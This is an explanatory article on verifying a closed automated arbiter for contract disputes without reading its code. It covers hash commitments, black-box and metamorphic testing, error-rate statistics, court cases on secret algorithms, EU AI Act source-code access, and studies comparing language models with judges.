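# Verifying the trustworthiness of an automated arbiter without inspecting its code

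## What an automated arbiter is and why its code may be closed

An automated arbiter is a computer system that decides whether the parties to an agreement have kept its rules. Some arbiters also carry out the remedy, for instance by transferring money from one party to the other. The system may be a few thousand lines of ordinary code or a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The people bound by its rulings can seldom inspect it, so they need other ways to find out whether to rely on it. Its owner may keep the code secret, and nobody could make much sense of a neural network's contents even if they were open.

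For example, a buyer and a supplier might have 10,000 disputed deliveries a year, in which the buyer claims that goods came late, short or damaged and the supplier denies it. For each disputed delivery, the buyer's payment, £5,000 on average, is held in escrow, where neither side can touch it until there is a ruling. The contract between these two parties contains the agreed rules, such as that goods must reach the loading bay by noon on the due date. A third company, the operator, runs the arbiter. Both parties submit their documents, and the arbiter returns a ruling of breach or no breach. The remedy follows at once. If the arbiter finds a breach, the money goes back to the buyer, and otherwise it goes to the supplier. About £50 million a year passes through this system, which the operator could alter at any time without either party noticing.

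The arbiter can make two kinds of error. A false breach is a ruling that the supplier broke a rule it had kept, and the supplier bears the cost. A missed breach is a ruling that the supplier kept a rule it had broken, and the buyer bears the cost. A single error rate does not distinguish between them. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 rulings are wrong, or 2%. If the errors split evenly, each party wrongly loses about £500,000 and the losses roughly cancel over the year. If all 200 are false breaches, the error rate is the same but the supplier is £1 million worse off.

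Black-box access is the ability only to submit cases and see the rulings. Parties in ordinary trade don't have this access by default. They see only the rulings in their own disputes, and they may submit invented cases only if the contract gives them that right.

### Reasons for keeping the code closed

The most familiar reason for keeping an arbiter's code closed is trade secrecy. The operator sells rulings, and a competitor with a copy of the program could sell the same ones. Another reason is security, because an attacker with a copy could test as many documents as he liked on his own machine, looking for one that changes a ruling.

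The parties may also want the details hidden from each other. Suppose the supplier learned that the arbiter treats a delivery as punctual whenever the lorry's location trace comes within 200 metres of the gate before noon. Its drivers would soon start parking outside the gate at 11.55 just to be counted as punctual. Tax authorities keep their audit criteria secret for the same reason. This protection weakens over time, however, because a party that receives thousands of rulings a year can infer many of the details from them.

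Disclosing a neural network's weights may achieve little, even if everyone consents to it. The weights are numbers, often billions of them, that training has adjusted to produce the right outputs. Some companies publish all of a network's weights, but a reader still could not point to the place where the network treats a smudged signature as proof of delivery, or say whether there is such a place. Researchers have made some progress in interpreting weights, but not enough to determine from them how a large network will rule on a class of disputes.

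Of these reasons, trade secrecy matters least to the parties, since it protects only the operator. The others would still apply if the operator had no competitors.

### What reading the code can establish

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016), a paper by computer scientists and legal scholars, argues that disclosing source code, the text that programmers write, is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a decision process is fair.

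The paper gives several reasons why access to source code is not sufficient. Most people cannot read it, and experts who can often fail to predict what a program will do. If a system learned its rule from data, the source code shows how it learned but not the rule itself. A program may also behave differently depending on the date, the files on the machine or the other software running beside it. The paper adds that any analysis of a program already written is incomplete, so observers can be certain of a property only if the designers built the system to guarantee it.

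A lottery is a simple example of the difficulty. Suppose the organiser publishes the program that draws the winners, and every expert agrees that it picks at random. The lottery may still be rigged, because, as Kroll and colleagues point out, nobody can tell from the code whether the organiser ran it once and announced the result or ran it fifty times and announced the result he liked. They work through this problem for the US State Department's diversity visa lottery.

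The lottery illustrates a more general problem. It is very hard for an outsider to tell which program a computer ran on a given occasion. The operator might show the buyer and supplier one program and decide their disputes with another. Logs do not prove which program ran, because whoever controls the machine can write them.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, had gone a step further in 1984, in his Turing Award lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Computers do not run source code directly. A program called a compiler first translates it into instructions for the machine. Thompson described how to alter a compiler so that whenever it translated the Unix login program, it made that program accept his secret password. Whenever the compiler translated its own source code, it also put both alterations into the new compiler. After compiling the altered compiler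 once, he could delete the malicious lines from its source. An honest engineer could then use that compiler to rebuild everything from clean source files, and the secret password would still work. An expert who certifies an arbiter's source code therefore hasn't established that the machine follows that code, because that also depends on every tool used to turn the code into a running program.

Disclosure is also often unnecessary, because techniques from computer science can establish particular facts about a secret program. The simplest is the commitment, a published fingerprint of a file that fixes the file's content without revealing it. A hash function computes the fingerprint by turning a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used standard, produces 64 characters. The string for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the string for "Hello" begins 185f8db3.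 Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string.

To commit to its arbiter, the operator joins a long random string *r* to the file *m* that holds the program and its weights, and publishes

*c* = SHA-256(*r* ‖ *m*),

where ‖ means "followed by". It keeps *r* and *m* to itself. The random string is there because otherwise an outsider could test guesses about a short or predictable file by hashing each guess. If a dispute arises a year later, the operator hands *r* and *m* to an expert under a duty of confidence, who repeats the calculation. A match shows that this is the very file to which the operator committed. If the operator has since changed a single weight, the strings will differ.

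Commitments also largely fix the lottery. An organiser who commits to the program and the list of entrants, then takes the random number from dice thrown in public, cannot run the draw again and choose the result they prefer. This secures "procedural regularity", Kroll and colleagues' term for decisions made under announced rules that apply consistently in each case. They add that a rule can be applied with perfect consistency and still be a bad rule.

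They also do not recommend black-box testing as a substitute for disclosure. Correct outputs on some inputs support conclusions about other inputs only if the observer knows something about the program's structure. An arbiter that rules correctly on 999 deliveries could logically do anything on the thousandth. The parties can reduce this worry with statistics and careful choice of cases, but they cannot eliminate it.

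### Two courts and two closed systems

The case for opening the code is stronger than this argument alone would suggest, and the best evidence for it comes from American litigation.

Between 2011 and 2015 the Houston school district appraised its teachers partly by a secret score. SAS, a software company, based the score on how much each teacher's pupils progressed in standardised tests compared with the state average. Education Week (2017) reported that neither the teachers nor the district could see how SAS calculated the scores. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and a score of −2.01 put a teacher in a lower category than −1.99, although the difference had no real meaning.

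The teachers' union sued, and the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) describes how little anyone could check the scores. The district admitted that it neither verified the scores nor paid anyone else to do so, and that teachers could not recompute their own. The union's expert also failed to recompute them, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher. Even when the district acknowledged a mistake in one teacher's data, correcting it would have meant paying for a new analysis of all teachers, which might have changed every other teacher's score.

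The judge let the teachers' procedural due process claim go forward. Procedural due process is the constitutional right to a fair hearing before the state takes away something the law protects, in this case a job. He ruled for the district on the other claims, including the claim that the scores were irrational. The two sides settled before a final judgment. According to the AFT, the national teachers' union, the district agreed to restrict its use of the scores and to pay $237,000 towards legal costs.

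The judge did not order SAS to open its code. In his view, the proper remedy for a secret method that denies due process was to strike down the district's policy and leave the trade secrets alone. He relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory's urine samples had been destroyed. An appeals court held that the controllers should have had the chance to test the samples themselves. A second laboratory can run such a test without knowing the first laboratory's secrets. On this reading, the teachers had a right to check their scores, and reading the code was one way to do so. In Houston it was the only way, because no independent party could measure a teacher's "effectiveness" and each score depended on data about thousands of other people. Where nobody can obtain the right answer independently, closed code leaves the people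 affected with no way to check the result.

Breath testing is a much easier case, since a chemist can prepare a sample of known strength. The New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008) concerned the Alcotest, a device that the state used to convict drunk drivers. The manufacturer, Draeger, at first refused to release the source code, so a retired judge appointed by the court to hear the evidence had to rely on black-box tests with known samples. After four months of testimony, he found the device reliable, on condition that the state made certain changes. The court saw considerable force in the view that a device's inner workings matter little if it keeps reading known samples correctly, but people's criminal liability was at stake. When Draeger changed its mind and joined the case, the court's short order in *State v. Chun* (2007) let the defendants have the code analysed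 at their own expense.

The review found one error that could produce a false result. The Alcotest measures each breath in two ways, by infrared light and by a fuel cell that reacts with alcohol, and reports the lowest acceptable reading. Two breaths give four readings. If these disagree too much, the driver gives a third breath, which makes six. The programmer had left room for only four, so the device overwrote the fuel-cell reading from the second breath. If that reading was the lowest, the device reported the next lowest, which was worse for the driver. One estimate before the court was that as many as 5% of drivers would ordinarily need a third breath. Tests on a uniform sample would rarely have triggered the fault, because in such tests the first two readings agree.

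Both independent experts who read the code also missed an adjustment that one of Draeger's programmers disclosed near the end of his testimony. When the fuel cell had aged, the software raised the fuel cell's reading by up to a quarter of the gap between the fuel-cell and infrared figures. The defendants asked what else might be hidden in the code. The court was not alarmed, and one of its two reasons was that the device had measured known samples accurately, which a fundamental defect should have prevented. Black-box testing had missed a fault that code review caught, but it helped to settle this doubt, which code review had left open. The defence expert also claimed that the code held thousands of errors, but this did not persuade the court, which attributed most of them to style.

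The court accepted the device with conditions. The state had to correct the overflow, turn a disabled error detector back on, and recalibrate every machine twice a year. It also had to recompute the result by a set formula in every pending case with three breath samples. From then on, only the manufacturer could alter the software, each printed report had to show the version number, and the state had to give the public notice of future changes in enough detail to identify them. The court declined to impose programming standards or to appoint an independent firm for later reviews. The matter returned to the court in 2013. Insurance Journal's *New Jersey High Court Upholds Reliability of Alcotest* (2013) reports that lawyers for 20 defendants claimed the state had never revised the software as ordered. The court again upheld the device.

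Teachers and drivers could appeal to the constitution because their opponent was the state. A buyer and a supplier can rely only on their contract, but they can negotiate it before the first dispute, and it is reasonable to ask for a confidential code review. How useful the review is depends on the kind of arbiter. If the arbiter uses a neural network, reviewers won't find an overflow in the weights, but faults like the one in New Jersey are likely to be in the ordinary code around the network, which reads the delivery notes, adds up the quantities and releases the money.

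### When European authorities can demand the source code

The European Union's AI Act allows access to source code only as a last resort. Under the version in the European Commission's *Article 74*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police the Act, get full access to a "high-risk" system's documentation and its training and test data where they need it for their work. To see the source code, they must make a reasoned request and meet two conditions (Article 74(13)). Access must be necessary to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and testing and auditing based on the provider's data and documentation must have been exhausted or have proved insufficient. The article gives no access to the parties to a dispute.

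Whether an arbiter counts as high-risk depends on Annex III, point 8(a), which covers AI that helps judicial authorities to interpret facts and law or to apply law to facts, and AI "used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution". The Commission published draft guidelines on this point in May 2026. Wolters Kluwer's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the guidelines include arbitration because an award has legal effects for the parties, while mediation will typically fall outside. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* lists as in scope a system that drafts decisions in small claims, which are similar to delivery disputes, from structured case data and templates. A system that only sorts incoming claims by subject is exempt.

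The buyer and supplier's arbiter would probably be high-risk if their contract gives its rulings the force of an arbitral award and they use those rulings in the Union. If a ruling only triggers a payment from escrow, the answer is less clear and depends on national law. The guidelines will not settle the question conclusively, because they remain non-binding even in final form, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026). The rules also fit awkwardly with an arbiter that decides alone, because the legislators had in mind AI that assists a human. In Recital 61, which the data-protection firm DATUREX reproduces, they insist that a human must make the final decision. The duties do not apply until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

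### Three separate questions

To decide whether to trust the arbiter, the buyer and the supplier need to know whether the system rules correctly, whether that system is the one in use, and what happens when it is wrong.

Each of these needs its own evidence. An excellent test result applies only to the copy that was tested, which the operator may since have replaced. Attestation, a signed statement by hardware of which program it is running, can show that the tested file is still running, but that file may rule badly. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, can establish that the committed model produced a particular ruling, but the ruling will still be wrong if somebody forged the delivery note. Even an arbiter that errs in only 1% of disputes sends £500,000 a year to the wrong party, so someone has to find those hundred cases, reverse the payments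 and bear the cost.

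## Writing down what the arbiter must be shown to do

"Trustworthy" is too vague to test. "Fair" is little better, because people want several things from a fair judge and some of them conflict, as Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* points out. Before testing, the buyer and the supplier need to replace such words with claims that a test could prove false, and agree what result counts as a pass. The table gives five claims that would suit their contract. The first depends on reference answers, which are rulings the parties agree in advance to count as correct. The numbers are illustrative, and the parties would negotiate their own.

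| Claim | Test | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| The arbiter rules correctly | Submit cases that have reference answers | False breaches in at most 2% of the cases the supplier should win; missed breaches in at most 0.5% of the cases the buyer should win |
| The same facts get the same ruling | Submit 200 cases five times each, reordering and rewording the documents without changing a fact | All five rulings agree in at least 199 cases |
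| Names make no difference | Swap the two companies' names throughout 500 cases, leaving the facts and roles alone | No more rulings change than when the parties resubmit the same cases unaltered, and the changes favour neither company |
| Private documents stay private | Put invented prices in one party's private documents, then search everything the other party receives | None of the invented prices appears |
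| The arbiter refuses cases outside its scope | Mix in disputes about patents, or about other contracts | It refuses at least 99% of these, and at most 1% of genuine delivery disputes |

Rewording matters most if the arbiter uses a language model. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) found in *Not ready for the bench* that such models' interpretations of legal texts are unstable and differ from people's. A party that discovered which phrasing swayed the arbiter in its favour would use it in every claim. The test should also vary the order of the documents. The order of evidence can sway even professional judges, according to Wills, who tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 for the same weakness.

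The name test needs a comparison with unaltered cases because some neural networks give slightly different answers each time. Without it, the parties might mistake random variation for favouritism. The privacy test covers only what leaks through the arbiter's output, so it would not detect the operator's staff reading the supplier's price list. The limit on refusing genuine disputes stops an arbiter from passing by refusing every case. When the arbiter does refuse a case, the money stays in escrow until a human arbitrator decides.

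An arbiter that ruled "no breach" in every delivery dispute would be consistent, ignore the parties' names and leak no information, so only the comparison with reference answers would show that it was faulty.

### The cost of each kind of error

Suppose that the supplier is in the right in 7,000 of the year's 10,000 disputes and the buyer in the other 3,000, and that the arbiter gets 2% of each group wrong. Suppose also that the parties have softened their contract. After a finding of breach, the money now stays in escrow for a month while the supplier can appeal to a human. If a supplier with a good case always wins its appeal, a wrongly withheld payment costs it only about £500 in interest and staff time. A wrongly released payment leaves escrow at once, and the buyer loses the full £5,000. The errors then cost

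7,000 × 0.02 × £500 + 3,000 × 0.02 × £5,000 = £70,000 + £300,000 = £370,000 a year.

The smaller group of disputes accounts for £300,000 of this, which a single accuracy figure of 98% would not show.

A less accurate arbiter can even cause smaller total losses. If it wrongly withheld 4% of the payments due to the supplier and wrongly released 1% of those due back to the buyer, it would make 310 errors instead of 200, but they would cost £290,000 in total. The supplier would object, because its own losses would double to £140,000.

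Nor can the parties simply tell the operator to make the total as low as possible. If *p* is the probability that the supplier broke the rule, an arbiter with that aim would find a breach whenever

*p* × £5,000 > (1 − *p*) × £500,

that is, whenever *p* exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. No sensible supplier would sign a contract under which a 10% suspicion of lateness blocked its payment. The table therefore sets a separate ceiling for each kind of error. At those ceilings the supplier would lose about £70,000 a year and the buyer about £75,000. Ceilings this low take many test cases to confirm, but they tell each side what it is risking.

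### Rules and standards

Both ceilings assume that somebody knows which party was in the right. How safe that assumption is depends on the clause. Lawyers distinguish rules, which fix in advance what counts as compliance, from standards, which leave it to judgement in the circumstances. "Delivery by noon on Friday" is a rule, so anyone who accepts that the goods arrived at 12.05 will agree they were late. "The supplier shall pack the goods with reasonable care" is a standard, and two honest people can look at the same crushed box and disagree about whether the supplier met it.

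Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, measured how much people's ideas of "reasonable" vary. They asked 500 people 25 questions, such as how many weeks a building project may overrun. About half gave the reasonable number and the rest gave the ideal one. The researchers also asked 26 language models for the reasonable number, 20 times each. The models' answers mostly fell within the human range, but the spread differed significantly on 20 questions, usually because the models' answers varied less. When the question was what extra cost is reasonable on a $10,000 building contract, people's answers typically differed from their median by $500, while at least half of the models' answers were the same figure.

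The models' answers also favoured companies on several questions. Their median for how long an employer may bar a former employee from working for competitors was 12 months, compared with 6 months for the human respondents. Their median for the share of profits a carmaker should spend on extra safety features was 5%, compared with 15% for the respondents. Across all the questions, the models' answers were slightly closer to those of respondents who were white, male, older or more educated. The questions were short and included no case facts, so the answers reveal little about how a model would weigh a full file. But they show that a reference answer for "reasonable care" depends on whom the parties ask.

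The answer also depends on how the parties ask. Patel and colleagues took 13 of their questions from a 2018 survey by Kevin Tobia, who found that people place "reasonable" somewhere between what they think is average and what they think is ideal. A panel of freight managers would probably set a lower standard if the parties asked how carriers usually pack than if they asked how carriers should pack.

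The parties can avoid some of this by turning standards into rules. They might require straps on every pallet and a temperature below 5°C for chilled goods on arrival. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) notes that algorithms can be far more complex than traditional legal rules and so can cover more special situations. However, the arbiter will apply a badly drafted rule exactly as written. Some questions will also always need judgement, such as whether a driver who found the bay locked should have left the pallets in the rain.

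### How often qualified people disagree

For those questions, the parties need to know how much experts would agree with one another. The obvious test is to give many judges the same file, but researchers seldom manage it. *The Judge Variable* (2025) calls recruiting judges for such an experiment impractical because they tend to take offence at the suggestion that they are inconsistent.

Indirect evidence suggests that one expert's opinion is an unreliable reference. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a negotiated term in signed contracts and asked readers to predict it from the rest. Ordinary people were right about half the time, twice the rate of chance, and law students did barely better. Experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time and language models 88%. In a study of law teaching, Salinas (2026) reports that evaluators flagged 12.06% of law professors' answers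 as harmful, against 3.53% of language models'. None of these figures measures how often arbitrators disagree.

This limits what an agreement score can show. Suppose that in packing disputes each expert has a 90% chance of giving the answer that most experts would give, independently of the others. Two experts will then agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. An arbiter that always gave the majority answer would score only 90% against a single expert, and one that departed from the majority in 5% of cases would score 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%. So either a nearly perfect arbiter or a rather careless one might score in the high eighties. A score of 97% would be suspicious, because it would suggest that the arbiter had learned one expert's habits. For the noon rule, experts who accept the same arrival time will nearly always agree, so the parties can take the score at face value.

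Averaging many experts' answers reduces noise, but it makes a system that gives middling answers look good. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) used judges' average sentence as its benchmark and found that every model deviated less from it than the judges did. The paper suggests that well-prompted models can therefore sentence more accurately than judges. But if three judges give two, four and six years, and the right sentence is six, a model that gives four matches the average exactly and is still less accurate than the harshest judge. The average also preserves any bias that the judges share.

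### Posner and Saran's experiments

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago have compared language models with judges on the same cases. The interpretation of their results depends almost entirely on which standard the models are measured against.

In the first experiment, described in *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study. The case had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the reverse was true of the judges. Students in the earlier study had decided much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge by rewording its instructions,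 but this didn't work.

When precedent supports the conviction and the defendant is sympathetic, a reference answer based on precedent makes a model that upholds the conviction right and a judge who gives way to sympathy wrong. The same model may have failed if the reference answer is instead based on what experienced judges tend to do. Posner and Saran say that GPT-4o followed the law more accurately than the judges, but they leave open whether this made it a better or worse judge, since most people would agree that the students it resembled were not qualified to be judges.

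Their follow-up paper, *Silicon Formalism*, concerns a passenger hurt in a car accident after a friend offered a lift. The court must decide which of two states' laws governs the claim. In some versions it has to apply a rule, such as using the law of the place where the accident happened, and in others a more flexible standard. The versions also differ in how sympathetic the parties are and where the accident took place. The legal blog Lawtee reports in *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* that GPT-5, compared with 61 federal judges, was right in 100% of its decisions. The judges reached inconsistent outcomes and occasionally made factual or legal mistakes, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026.

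Some of GPT-5's advantage is real however we define a correct decision, because nobody would defend a judge who misread the facts. The rest is debatable because the paper counts every departure from the law as an error, though Posner and Saran concede that a judge who departs from the obvious reading of a standard may be using the discretion it allows. In his lecture, Posner observed that law students also apply the law rigidly and asked whether we would want them to be judges.

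The buyer and the supplier must agree whether to check the arbiter's rulings against the words of the contract or against the judgment of an experienced arbitrator. Suppose a lorry arrives late, at 12.05, because its driver stopped to help at a road accident. This is a breach under the words of the contract, but an experienced arbitrator might excuse it. Either answer can serve as the reference, so long as the parties choose before they see the ruling. If they wait, the loser will insist the other answer was right.

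They can also record the direction in which the arbiter errs. *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 256 criminal cases from 18 countries and had lawyers write three judgments for each. One was the court's actual decision, one applied the statute regardless of the circumstances, and one argued from the story without proper legal support. The study then used 128 of the cases to measure which judgment each model's outcome was closest to. GPT-5.6 was closest to the court's decision in 93.75% of them, to the rigid judgment in 5.47% and to the unsupported one in 0.78%. For Qwen3.8-27B, a model with published weights, the figures were 54.69%, 14.84% and 30.47%. GPT-5.6 missed only eight cases, too few to establish a direction, but the other three commercial models also erred more often on the rigid side. The recordings were public, so some models may have been trained on these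 cases. The method would still suit packing disputes, where an arbiter that reads the contract too literally needs a different correction from one that invents excuses.

### Who writes the test cases

Reference answers for interpretation may not exist. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that no experiment can show whether a model interprets correctly, because nobody has access to the true legal meaning. Arbel and Hoffman replied to this objection by testing models on hidden contract terms, where the correct answer is what the parties actually wrote. The buyer and the supplier could likewise hide clauses from their own earlier contracts, and could add old disputes that they settled by agreement. This would not give them reference answers for questions on which they never agreed. Arbel and Hoffman also found that the models were nearly perfect when the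 hidden term was commercially normal but right only about 60% of the time when it was unusual, so a good test includes many of the contract's unusual clauses.

The parties should be wary of letting another language model grade the results. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber and found that another model's grades differed substantially from the human examiners' marks. Salinas, however, found that a separate model could reliably extend the experts' evaluation to new systems. Because these findings conflict, people should first grade a sample of the parties' own cases and check whether the model's grades match theirs.

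The operator should not write the cases, because it could tune the arbiter to pass them. Stanford Law School's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* describes a proposal for independent public bodies, such as the US standards agency NIST, to test legal AI where there is enough money. Two companies with a delivery contract can't count on that, but each can write half the cases. Each has good reason to look for cases in which the arbiter might wrongly rule against it, so together they should cover both kinds of error. But each also has reason to slant the reference answers and to withdraw any case whose result is inconvenient.

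Commitments, the published fingerprints described earlier, prevent the withdrawals and fix the answers in time:

1. The operator commits to the arbiter's file, so that it can't adapt the arbiter to the cases later without being caught.
2. Each party writes its cases with proposed answers, adds a fresh random string to each, and publishes a separate fingerprint for every case.
3. Once both sets of fingerprints are public, the parties show the cases to each other and to a panel of three arbitrators, who check that they match. Where the parties disagree about an answer, the panel votes without knowing who wrote the case.
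4. The parties commit to the final list of reference answers, and only then submit the cases to the arbiter.

The number of fingerprints is public, so a supplier cannot see the rulings first and then quietly drop the cases in which the arbiter wrongly favoured it. The contract should set a penalty for refusing to reveal a case when its turn comes. Separate fingerprints also let a party hold some cases back for a later test and still prove when it wrote them.

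A commitment does not ensure that a case is sensible or its answer right, so the panel's work in the third step matters most. The parties should record the panel's votes. If the panel split two to one on whether a pallet was packed with reasonable care, the arbiter should not fail the test for siding with the minority.

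## Testing the arbiter's rulings from outside

Once the parties have fixed the cases and reference answers, they can test the arbiter with black-box access alone. They submit each case, compare the ruling with the reference answer and count the errors. It is harder to choose cases that resemble future disputes and to know how much a given number of correct rulings proves.

### Running the test

Most test cases should come from real disputes. The parties can take last year's 10,000 files, sort them by type (late, short or damaged goods) and value, and draw at random within each group. High-value deliveries need their own group because they are rare. If 100 deliveries were worth more than £50,000 each, a plain random sample of 600 files would contain about six of them, although they account for at least a tenth of the money. The parties can also invent cases to cover situations missing from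 last year's files, but they should score these separately because they were not drawn at random.

The operator sees the case files but not the reference answers. The files go in through the same channel as real disputes, in mixed order and without being marked as tests. The parties record every ruling, including refusals and failures to answer. They count false breaches and missed breaches separately, and for each they report the number of cases, the number of errors and the range of error rates consistent with both. The range is needed because no errors in 50 cases is weaker evidence of a low error rate than no errors in 5,000.

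### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the arbiter gets a fraction *p* of cases wrong. It then has a chance of 1 − *p* of getting a randomly drawn case right, and a chance of (1 − *p*)ⁿ of getting *n* independent cases all right. To find the highest error rate that a clean result leaves plausible, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, which gives

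*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If an arbiter rules on 300 test cases without an error, we can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 1%. With 3,000 cases, the limit falls to about 0.1%. An arbiter with an error rate above the limit would get through the same test without an error less than 5% of the time. The 95% is not the probability that the arbiter is good, which also depends on how common bad arbiters are.

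The contract allows false breaches in up to 2% of the cases the supplier should win, so 150 such cases without an error are enough to test that limit. The limit for missed breaches is 0.5%, which requires 600 cases without an error among those the buyer should win. The buyer should win only about three disputes in ten, so the parties would have to draw about 2,000 files to find 600 such cases.

Requiring a perfect score is hard on a good arbiter. One that misses only 0.1% of breaches, a fifth of what the contract allows, would still make at least one error in 600 cases about 45% of the time. The parties can allow a few errors if they test more cases:

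| Errors allowed | Cases needed for the 2% ceiling | Cases needed for the 0.5% ceiling | Chance that an arbiter with a fifth of the permitted error rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 600 | 55% |
| 1 | 240 | 950 | 75% |
| 2 | 315 | 1,260 | 87% |
| 3 | 390 | 1,550 | 93% |

They must choose a row before the test begins. If the operator could ask for more cases after each error, a bad arbiter would have many chances to pass.

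### What breaks the bound

The calculation assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the disputes the arbiter will later decide. Old disputes that the parties settled by agreement come with reference answers, but they are probably easier than the ones the parties fought over, so an arbiter could do well on them and badly in real use. The test cases should also have roughly the same mix of dispute types as real use. Suppose the parties test 200 late deliveries, 200 short ones and 200 damaged ones, and the arbiter gets all 600 right. If 60% of real disputes are about lateness, the parties cannot claim an error rate below 3/600, or 0.5%. The 200 late cases rule out only error rates above 3/200, or 1.5%, in that group, so the overall rate could be as high as 0.6 × 1.5% = 0.9%.

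The cases must also be independent. Thirty disputes, each reworded ten times, make 300 files but provide little more evidence than thirty cases, for which the bound is 10%.

If the panel got 1% of the reference answers wrong, a perfect arbiter would appear to make six errors in 600 cases. The panel should look again at every case where the ruling and the reference answer differ, without knowing which is which. It should also recheck a random sample of the cases where they agree, because rechecking only the disagreements can lower the arbiter's measured error rate but never raise it.

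Allowing repeated attempts at the test also weakens the result. An arbiter that errs in 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of getting 300 cases right in a row. If the operator submits twenty versions with that same error rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%.

Finally, part of the system may change after the test. The operator's commitment fixes only the operator's own file, but the arbiter may send each case to a language model on another company's computers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes warn in *Reliability without Validity* (2026) that providers sometimes update these models without announcing it. A contract that relies on such a model should require notice of every change and a new test afterwards.

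### Tests that need no reference answer

The parties can learn a good deal about the arbiter without agreeing on who should win. They submit a case, then resubmit it with a change that should have an obvious effect on the ruling, or none, a method software engineers call metamorphic testing. Repeating a case, rewording it or swapping the companies' names should not change the ruling, while changing a decisive fact should reverse it. Posner and Saran applied the same idea by varying precedent, which should affect an appeal, and sympathy for the defendant, which should not.

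In a hypothetical example of the name test, a buyer called Ashby and a supplier called Brook submit each of 500 files twice without changes. Six rulings differ between the two runs, which shows how much the arbiter varies by chance. The parties then swap the names throughout each file, so that Brook is the buyer and Ashby the supplier, and submit the files once more. This time, 21 rulings differ from the first run.

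When a ruling changes after the names are swapped, the same name has won both times. For example, if the arbiter first finds no breach with Brook as the supplier, then finds a breach with Brook as the buyer, Brook has won twice. Suppose Brook won both times in 17 of the 21 changed cases and Ashby in the other four. If names made no difference, each would be equally likely to benefit from a change, and a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would happen only about 0.7% of the time. More rulings changed than in the plain repeat, and the changes favoured Brook, so the arbiter has failed both parts of the test without anyone having to decide who deserved to win any of the 500 disputes.

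The arbiter that always rules "no breach" would pass this test too, but it would fail once the parties changed a decisive fact. They might take a file in which the lorry arrived at 11.00 and change the arrival to 13.00 in the gate log, the driver's receipt and the location trace. The ruling should change from no breach to breach. They can then try 12.00 and keep halving the interval that contains the change, which locates it to within a minute in seven further submissions. If the ruling changes at 12.15, the arbiter is allowing fifteen minutes' grace that the contract doesn't contain. This search assumes that the ruling changes only once. A neural network might switch back and forth, so it would be safer to submit a version for every minute.

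These tests cannot detect an error that is the same in both versions. If the arbiter reads "noon" correctly but attributes every delivery to the wrong supplier, its ruling may change with the arrival time as it should and still be wrong.

### The No-Data Algorithm

de Wynter (2026), in *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators*, proposes a more ambitious procedure for cases where reference answers do not exist. The No-Data Algorithm takes its inspiration from zero-knowledge proofs. An evaluator, here the arbiter, has to convince a verifier that it knows how to label cases correctly, and the verifier doesn't know the labels either.

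The method assumes that there are only two possible labels, such as breach and no breach. It also assumes that the correct label follows from a rubric, an agreed list of yes-or-no questions, and a rule for combining the answers. For a packing dispute the questions might be whether the supplier strapped every pallet and whether any box overhung the edge. The arbiter receives the questions but not the combining rule, which it claims to know. The procedure for each case is as follows:

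1. The arbiter writes a new case that it claims is equivalent to the original, and proposes a label. It cannot change either afterwards.
2. The verifier chooses one of two challenges at random. It checks either that every relevant part of the original has a counterpart in the new case with the same answers, or that the rubric as a whole gives the same string of answers for both cases.
3. If the arbiter fails the challenge, the case counts as a failure. If it passes, they play another round, up to an agreed number *r*.

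The main result is the arbiter's success rate, which is the share of cases in which it passes every round. The algorithm also reverses the labels of some failed cases, with a probability that the user sets, but de Wynter recommends relying on the success rate.

An arbiter that doesn't know the right label might prepare a new case that would pass one of the challenges, but according to the paper it cannot prepare for both. According to the proof, its chance of escaping detection after r rounds is (1/4)ʳ, or about 1.6% after three rounds. Choosing the challenge at random would by itself only halve that chance each round, so the figure of a quarter also depends on the arbiter sometimes failing the challenge it prepared for. The guarantee is relative to the rubric, so an arbiter can pass and still rule badly if the parties have left out an important question.

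de Wynter tested the method in West Frisian, a language with about half a million speakers and almost no labelled data. The material was 1,015 questions with GPT-4o's answers, which professionals translated and four native speakers labelled. GPT-4.1 played both the evaluator and the verifier, and had to decide whether each answer met six criteria, such as being in West Frisian and free of syntax errors. With the right rubric it succeeded in about 87% of the test cases. When it worked from a rubric for a different task, its success rate fell to about 1%. A smaller model with poor West Frisian managed about 35% even with the right rubric.

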